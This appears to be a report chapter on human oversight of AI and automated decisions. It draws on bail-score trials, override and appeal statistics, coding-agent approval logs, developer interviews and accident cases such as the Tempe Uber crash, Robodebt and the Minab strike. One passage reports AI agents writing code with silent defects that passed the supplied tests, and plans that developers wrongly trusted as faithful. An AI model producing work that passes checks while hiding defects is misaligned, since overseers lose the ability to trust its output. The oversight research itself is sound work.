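### Judges with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of AI advice in court. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new offence. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of the trial, which randomly determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

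The difficulty is that half of the mistakes are invisible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the court records show it. If a judge requires bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, nothing shows it, because nobody knows what that person would have done. Random assignment gets around part of this. The two groups of arrestees should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so a change in one count implies an equal and opposite change in the other:

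$$\Delta(\text{unnecessary bail}) = -\,\Delta(\text{releases without a new offence})$$

Suppose there are 1,000 arrestees in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who commit no new offence, and with the score, the judge releases 620. The score has then spared about 20 people from unnecessary bail, although nobody can identify them or say how many others there are.

The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the rate of mistakes. Following the tool in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

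This is strong evidence that the score didn't help in that court, but weaker evidence about other courts, as a second trial of the same tool shows. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. When the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually harsher in Wisconsin, but the judge was harsher in Utah. When the tool favoured release, Utah judges released about 28% of people if they could see its advice and about 20% if they couldn't.

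Imai and colleagues warn that raw figures on later arrests can't settle whether the judge or the tool was right. Among the cases in which the judge didn't see the score, 9.8% of people whom both the judge and the tool would release were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of people for whom the judge set bail although the tool favoured release. The judges may have noticed a danger that the tool missed, or bail itself may have made things worse, for instance if someone lost a job while in jail. Imai and colleagues propose weighing what would happen to each person under both decisions, so that someone whom bail would stop from committing a crime counts differently from someone for whom it would be counterproductive.

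The modest effect in Wisconsin seems typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. But averages can hide larger effects in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in close cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime presumably faces less blame if the tool advised the release.

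### Overrides that hurt and overrides that help

Trials of this kind measure the average effect of showing people a score, while override records can show what happens when a person departs from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied overrides by bail judges in one US city. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version of the study.

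*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

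Both findings can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. The bail study tested whether overrides led to better decisions than the algorithm's own. The child-welfare study tested whether people overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, which they could do while still adding many errors. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have produced without the fault, and it didn't show that the overrides made children safer.

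Whether a reviewer's overrides help or harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a claims reviewer overrides 30% of the AI's wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong on 5% of 1,000 claims, she corrects 15 errors and adds 95. If a fault makes it wrong on 40%, she corrects 120 and adds 60, even though her judgement hasn't changed.

Errors caused by faulty inputs may also have been easier for call screeners to recognise. A screener could hear the caller's account and look up the family's history, so a low score for a family with many earlier reports would have looked odd. When a working algorithm is wrong about a defendant, by contrast, the facts in the file are usually misleading, and a judge who reads the same file has little to go on except an impression.

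Removing the power to override on the basis of the bail results alone would leave an organisation with no protection when an input fails. It would do better to keep the power and find out who uses it well. The insurer could reinvestigate a sample of each reviewer's overrides and tell her the results. With only 20 overrides per reviewer, much of the ranking would be due to chance, so the insurer would need to wait for more results before comparing reviewers.

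### What appeal rates can show

An appeal is also a request for an override, made by the person affected. The appeal figures for the claims office were invented, but real records also show that few people appeal.

Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans under a public programme, often require approval before a treatment. According to KFF, an American health policy research group, insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for approval in whole or in part in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. Appeals were even rarer in the insurance that individuals buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims there in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the refusals appealed.

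The first result applies only to refusals that somebody appealed, so it does not show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives 9.6%, the share of all refusals that ended in a reversal. From the appeal records alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every other refusal was right, to 97.9%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong.

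People don't appeal at random, so the reversal rate among appealed refusals can't simply be applied to the refusals that nobody appealed. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong and she already has the missing document, which would make the unappealed refusals sounder than the appealed ones. But a patient who is too ill or confused to appeal may have just as good a case. An insurer may also reverse a decision because it received new evidence or decided that a small claim wasn't worth a dispute, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless.

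To narrow the range, someone has to review refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose an auditor re-decides 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 60 were wrong. That is an error rate of 20%, plus or minus about five percentage points. Combined with the appeals, it would imply that about 27% of all refusals were wrong, far below four in five.

The same caution applies to figures from online platforms in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms restrict content billions of times a year, so these disputes cover a tiny share of decisions and come from determined users. Neither the American nor the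 European figures separate decisions by software from decisions by staff, so they are evidence about review on request in general, and only indirectly about AI.

### Approving and supervising software agents

Users of software agents leave much larger records. In Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer steps one by one and interrupted more often. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This rate doesn't show how carefully users checked the requests, because usage logs don't record which ones should have been refused.

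The comparison between new and experienced users may also be skewed, because people who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. The logs therefore don't prove that practice changes how people supervise. They are better evidence of whether the agent or the user starts a pause. On the most complex tasks, according to Anthropic, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Much of the human control in such tasks therefore depends on the agent recognising that it needs help.

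Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents every day. They set rules before starting, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. A developer can therefore use several of the common approaches on one task. Reviewing the result was hard because the agent had written code that the developer had never thought through.

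To save effort, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is dangerous, since all the silent defects in the coding experiment had passed the supplied tests. Drawing on the same interviews, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Even experienced developers relied on the agent too much when it worked in a programming language they didn't know. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them, but theirs is a position paper with no measurements of its own.

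Interviews are good for discovering habits that nobody thought to log, but they can't establish how common a habit is or how many errors it lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that less experienced developers have more trouble. That seems likely, but their interviews couldn't test it.

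### Three months of reviewing chats

Few studies have followed reviewers for longer than a session, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, which 159 students on the course used. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, in addition to teaching and marking.

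The tutors found this sampling audit repetitive and, worse, couldn't tell whether it did any good. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before using them to change the assistant, so only one update included them. The tutors also had little contact with the students whose conversations they read.

Researchers then changed the tutors' screen. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples gave them some sense of working together. They still doubted whether their comments mattered. No screen design could have removed that doubt, because the comments had no way to affect the assistant's behaviour.

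With only eight tutors, the study can't show how common such boredom is, and it didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It does suggest that when an auditor finds that the AI misreads handwritten invoices, the insurer should tell her what happened next, even if the engineers disagreed. Otherwise she has little reason to keep reading claims as carefully as she did at first.

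### Staffing for driverless cars

Waymo's figure of about 70 people on duty to help 3,000 driverless taxis works out at one person for every 43 cars. If each person helps one car at a time, no more than 2.3% of the fleet can get help at once, so the average car must need help less than 2.3% of the time, or the queue would keep growing.

Cruise, a competitor that has since stopped running taxis, gave comparable figures in 2023. It had one remote helper for every 15 to 20 cars, and its cars got remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, helpers would have been busy for 30% to 80% of their shift, leaving time to handle a moderate increase in requests.

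These ratios come from the companies and describe normal conditions. They are weak evidence of safety, because a company could reach one helper per 43 cars by having excellent cars or by leaving cars waiting for help. They also don't measure how often helpers give wrong advice, or how often cars fail to ask for help when they should. A city judging the arrangement would need the average number of staff and the waiting times on the worst days, such as the day of the San Francisco power cut.

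### Employers who believed that a person decided

All of these records depend on the organisation knowing what its people do. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined this in recruitment by talking to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most had thought that their tools only supported a human decision, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

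An employer can honestly but wrongly believe that a person makes all its hiring decisions. Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications. The software has rejected the other 1,950 people, whose applications nobody opened. The regulator therefore wants employers that involve a person in one stage of hiring to do so for every candidate at that stage.

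Surveys suggest that human oversight is much more common. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research on organisations that use AI, in which 84% reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered all kinds of AI use and the regulator looked only at hiring. Still, the employers in the recruitment study would presumably have told a survey that people checked their tools' outputs.

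The recruitment study was not an audit, and it reported "many" rather than a rate. The employers also volunteered, which could bias the result in either direction. The problem may be more common elsewhere if those with the least to hide were the most willing to talk, but firms with doubts about their systems may equally have come forward for advice. ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably automating such decisions, and that they agreed to act on its recommendations. Counting how many rejected applications a person had opened before the rejection went out would be a simple way to check whether they have done so.

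## Reports of individual failures and rescues

Trials and usage logs can measure how often people correct a system, but they rarely show why someone failed to. Accident investigators can sometimes find out why by reconstructing events second by second, using recordings and interviews that few researchers get. Their reports are good evidence of how an arrangement for human control can break down, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

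### A safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on live monitoring. The car drove itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

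| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency but holds back hard braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

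The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, leaving the operator that second to respond. If a crash had become unavoidable by then, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

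That left the operator as the last protection. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, which is short but probably enough. The operator did not notice Herzberg in time. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

Several other arrangements might have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had also put two people in each car. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Auditing a sample of them could have uncovered the phone use. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, left Volvo's braking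 on, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Headlines blamed human error, although the operators had no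 direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Elish doesn't find a crumple zone in every accident. When a fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, the manufacturer was blamed, not the technicians.

Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, but wrote before the investigators had finished, and their findings fit only part of Elish's idea. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake and enough time, so she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez did not need to, according to the investigators' figures.

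The idea fits better when applied to who else could have prevented the crash. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little to stop them from growing complacent. She had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone. Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the first. If so, more of the blame belongs to her employer. It seems that Vasquez deserved the blame she received, but that the managers who removed the second operator deserved some too, because their decision made a lapse like hers more likely and more dangerous.

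The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". A reasonable argument for this view is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Elish also accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society.

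Vasquez had a clear responsibility, knew that Uber banned phones, and sat in front of a camera, but she still took her eyes off the road, perhaps because nobody checked the recordings. A chime after an operator looks away for a few seconds is probably a better incentive than a small chance of prosecution years later. If naming a responsible person makes people more careful, a company should name the manager who decides how many operators to put in a car, as well as the operator.

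### Robodebt

In Tempe, a person failed to check the system. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, the government removed most human checking and left recipients to object if a debt was wrong. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that Robodebt was not technically AI. It applied a fixed rule, but the question of who checks the result is the same.

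The rule was income averaging. According to Law Society Journal, the welfare department took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging would give her an income of 1,000 dollars in each of those 13 fortnights. If each dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents, the system would calculate a debt of 6,500 dollars, although she owed nothing.

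Before the scheme, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, they could need payslips more than five years old. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry the government set up later, found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

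Review on request worked for some of those who used it, but it did not correct the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. The department did not appeal those decisions, though an appeal would have brought the question before a higher body, and it kept using income averaging for everybody else.

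Requiring an official to approve each debt would have helped only if the official had looked at payslips, because the department's arithmetic was correct. A sampling audit that recalculated a few hundred debts from payroll records would have exposed the fault within weeks, but the department would also have had to be willing to act on it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. That change was an operating limit, and making it in 2015 would have prevented most of the harm.

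### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths, and The Decoder puts the number of children killed at about 120. Much of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

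At least one American missile hit the school in Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports a preliminary finding that the military had used outdated target data. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Air Force Times reports that satellite images show a wall between the school and the compound by 2016, and that the school had its own website. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*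 (2026).

The role of AI is disputed. The military used Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that officials thought the mistake was probably an ordinary human error. In later coverage, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which officials blame over-reliance on AI, among other causes.

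Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in a narrow sense, because software that accurately passes on an outdated record is working as designed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision.

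Even if they are right, that is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked. A person's approval might satisfy the American rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment", but 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people can work at once, and planners may have prepared targets long before, so this is not the time each target received. But if verifying a target afresh took one person two hours, 84 people would have had to work around the clock to verify all 1,000 that day. The public doesn't know how many people checked the targets, or how long they spent.

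More time would not have helped an approver who saw only the old record, which described a military site. If the officials' accounts are accurate, the approver lacked access to the facts. An operating limit that blocked strikes on any target nobody had verified within the past year could have supplied that access. The software's warnings apparently served much the same purpose, but people could ignore them. A peacetime audit of old records could also have found the school without time pressure, since the wall had been there for about ten years. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks will help only if they draw on sources other than the same old records.

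### Waymo and the freeway ban

Regulators can impose an operating limit when a company's own controls fail. In early November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

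If the cars' software registered the closed road as open, nothing would have prompted a request for remote advice, and doubling the remote staff would have made no difference. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May. The DMV responded then with narrower restrictions and corrective measures, which evidently didn't solve the problem.

The new limit is crude, but it is easier to apply than a ban on entering construction zones. To avoid a construction zone, a car has to recognise it, which Waymo's cars had failed to do, whereas a map shows whether the car is on a freeway. The DMV also doesn't have to find the fault itself, because the ban stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Testing with trained specialists continues, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo went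 beyond the order and paused freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

A ban like this would have prevented the November incidents if the DMV had imposed it in May. But it may also lead to injuries if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). However, an average over all roads can't establish how dangerous the cars are to a construction crew on a freeway at night, and the crew never chose to take that risk.

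### Petrov and the missile warning

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who was right to distrust a machine. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received warnings from satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

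Petrov's role was close to approval of each output, and it worked because he had information the satellite system did not use. He told David Hoffman, whose account appeared in the Washington Post in 1999, that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

The rarity of nuclear attacks also supports his judgement. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system never missed an attack but raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine, even though it was right on 99.9% of nights. Unusually tense relations between the two countries that month may have made an attack more likely, but if attacks were still rare, most alarms from even an accurate system would be false.

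Petrov was less certain than the story suggests. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had thought the odds of a false alarm were 50-50. A different report from him might not have led to war, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. A rule that required satellites and radar to agree might have stopped the false alarm without relying on his judgement. However, it would have delayed warning of a real attack, because ground radar detects a missile only after it has risen above the horizon.

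### Why such reports mislead about frequency

Petrov's decision remained secret until the 1990s, and most successful corrections never become public. A driver who brakes in time for a pedestrian just drives on. Investigations follow deaths or scandals, so their reports will contain far more failures than rescues, whatever the true proportion.

Suppose the operators of a test fleet face 1,000 dangerous errors by their cars in a year. If they catch 990, there are ten crashes, and if they catch 900, there are 100. Either way, every crash report describes an operator who failed, so a reader who sees only a few reports can't tell whether operators catch 99% of dangerous errors or 90%.

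Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators told the investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside a crosswalk, but the crash report has no count of how often an operator prevented a collision. One death in 50,000 trips is not a fair estimate of the risk, because the investigators looked at that route only after somebody had died there.

The severity of the harm also affects whether a failure is investigated. If a missile had hit an empty warehouse because of an equally outdated record, there would probably have been no public inquiry. Robodebt's errors were spread over hundreds of thousands of letters that each looked like an ordinary debt notice, and the Royal Commission began only in 2022.

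Needless overrides are the least visible. An operator who brakes hard for a plastic bag leaves no accident to investigate, and an officer who dismisses a valid warning may never learn of the mistake if the danger passes anyway. Stories like Petrov's can therefore make human intervention look better than it is, though crash reports can also make it look worse.

An organisation can correct for some of this by examining the interventions that nobody reports. After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the event in a simulation with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A company could also replay ordinary takeovers to see what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. That would separate many rescues from needless overrides, though a simulation can't fully predict how other people on the road would have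 reacted.

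## Hypothetical cases as a way to set the level of control

A hypothetical case lets people judge a control arrangement before anyone uses it, whereas accident reports and inquiries cover arrangements already tried. People can also change one fact in the case to see whether their judgement changes. Their answers are evidence of what they find acceptable and why. They can't show how often reviewers catch errors, because the writer of the case decides what the reviewer does.

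In 2019, Google called for an evaluation of the common approaches to human control. It wanted commentary on which ones are acceptable or best, with hypothetical examples from different contexts. As starting tools, it offered a grid that describes an operator's role and a list of questions about sensitive decisions.

### Google's grid and its four questions

The grid scores an operator from 0 to 3 on awareness, input and control.

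| Score | Awareness | Input | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows what the system is for and sees what goes in and comes out | Can't change the inputs directly | None |
| 1 | Understands roughly how it works and the commonest causes of mistakes | Can adjust the initial inputs, with guidance on when to do so | Chooses at the start whether to use the system |
| 2 | Understands it in detail, with training and tools for spotting problems | Also knows which factors influence the result most | Can also decline to use an output |
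| 3 | Can also investigate individual cases | Can also change how much each factor counts | Can also set custom limits on the system |

The insurer's reviewers might score 1 for awareness, 0 for input and 2 for control. Scoring the three separately helps reveal mismatches. For example, a reviewer with 2 for control and 0 for awareness is allowed to reject any output but has little idea which ones to reject.

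However, the grid has no column for time, workload or incentives, so a reviewer gets the same score with ten minutes per claim as with 58 seconds, and with a fixed salary as with a bonus that depends on low payouts. Google does discuss these pressures elsewhere in its paper, noting that reporting a problem takes time and can damage a reviewer's reputation if the alarm is false. The grid also covers only the operator, which leaves out the customer's power to object. It describes a role but doesn't indicate what scores a particular decision needs.

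Google's four questions are meant to help with that:

- Does the decision materially affect someone's life, as with credit, housing or medical treatment? Google thinks that leaving such decisions entirely to machines may be an affront to dignity, but that making all of them by hand would be too slow.
- Does it concern a new benefit or an existing one? Google advises a human review, where feasible, before an AI reduces the service that an existing customer receives.
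- Can the person contest it? Google believes that people worry much less about the process if they can get a meaningful human review.
- Could it affect human rights or the foundations of society? Google would never let an AI make the final decision on guilt or punishment in a criminal trial, even if the AI reduced bias.

The question about existing benefits is easy to answer for a pension but hard for an insurance claim, because the burst-pipe customer isn't receiving any money yet but has paid for her cover. The question can also mislead, since a first-time applicant with no income may need a benefit more than an existing recipient does. Answers to different questions can conflict too. An appeal makes a refusal contestable, but if it takes six weeks, it doesn't help a family that needs somewhere to sleep tonight. Google doesn't explain how to weigh one answer against another, and people's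 judgements about particular cases could help with this.

### Seven decisions put to the Swiss public

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked people in Switzerland about seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting a liability insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants for interview, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. The first survey had 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022, and the second had 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two. The researchers used quotas and weighting to make both samples representative of Swiss adults.

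For each decision, respondents chose the best arrangement. The figures are averages across all seven.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The share who wanted a person to decide, with or without advice, rose from 60% to 66%. The small fall in "AI only" could be due to chance.

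Acceptance varied widely between uses, which the averages don't show. In 2023, about 40% wanted high-impact decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a therapy, made only by people, and only about 3% accepted an AI ending a therapy without human oversight. About 40% found AI entirely acceptable for identifying fake news. Respondents also accepted AI more readily in medical diagnosis than in hiring, although the EU AI Act classes both uses as high-risk. Baumann and colleagues argue that rules should therefore distinguish more finely between uses, which seems right as far as public acceptance is concerned.

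The survey can't show why opinions changed. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news about AI's mistakes and biases played a part, since the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI had tripled. They also point to an earlier British survey that covered a wider range of uses, including virtual assistants, and found that people saw more benefit than cause for concern. The choice of cases can therefore affect how favourable the public seems towards AI.

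An insurer would have trouble using these results to choose an arrangement, because the options didn't include referral, sampling audits or review on request. Some respondents who wanted a person to check every decision might have settled for a check on the doubtful ones. Respondents didn't know how often the AI was wrong or how long a human decision would take. The answers are more than three years old, and respondents were told to consider the AI in use at the time, not "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence.

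Few respondents are likely to have applied for parole or sat on a parole board. A representative sample gives the views of the public, but the people affected by a decision may see it differently.

### Examples from regulators and lawyers

Regulators use hypothetical cases to show where a legal boundary lies. For example, the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful human involvement. In another case, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift without any review, so the decision is solely automated. A bank's decision about whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit is also solely automated if a person looks at the case only when the customer challenges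 the result.

These examples are clear, but they differ in several ways at once. The warning involves a review, past events and a reprimand, while the factory pay involves no review, a prediction and a wage. They therefore don't show whether the manager's review would still count if the software had predicted that the employee would be late. The ICO warns that complex profiling is hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge, so the review might well not count in that case.

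A borderline case would be more revealing. Suppose the manager confirms 60 warnings in an hour and changes none of them. She has the data, the training and the authority, and all 60 employees may really have been late. A regulator that explained whether she is meaningfully involved, and why, would help employers more than one that gave another example of a system that nobody checks. The ICO took comments on its draft (ICO, 2026) until 29 May, so employers and workers had a chance to ask for cases like this.

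A case can also fail because it leaves out the facts that matter. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, analyses four situations the councils might face: an officer gives feedback to a model during its training, a board chooses which AI tools to use, an officer corrects a model's errors, and a resident reports that an output is wrong. It concludes that neither the training feedback nor the board's choice directly triggers the rules on solely automated decisions.

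For the officer who corrects errors, they could only conclude that the rules might apply. That depends on whether the outputs are decisions about individuals, whether the system has in effect already made those decisions, and how much the decisions affect people. Under the reform then about to take effect, it would also depend on whether the decisions used sensitive data. The one-sentence description includes none of these details, so two lawyers could disagree about the case just because they had imagined different facts.

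### Working through a case in detail

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing down such facts. People filling it in describe the task, what the AI does, how it fails and who uses it. They then record who oversees the AI, what those overseers can see, what they have the authority to do, what their goals are and what limits their time. Finally, they describe how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. People complete the template separately for each layer of oversight.

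The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, software transcribes applicants' video interviews and rates their suitability. It may misjudge applicants whose accents it transcribes badly. One overseer therefore monitors the transcription errors for each applicant and can ignore the rating and assess the applicant personally. Others compare ratings across groups and can stop the software. The researchers noticed while writing all this down that responsibility was not clearly divided between the two official overseers, so each might leave a bad transcript to the other.

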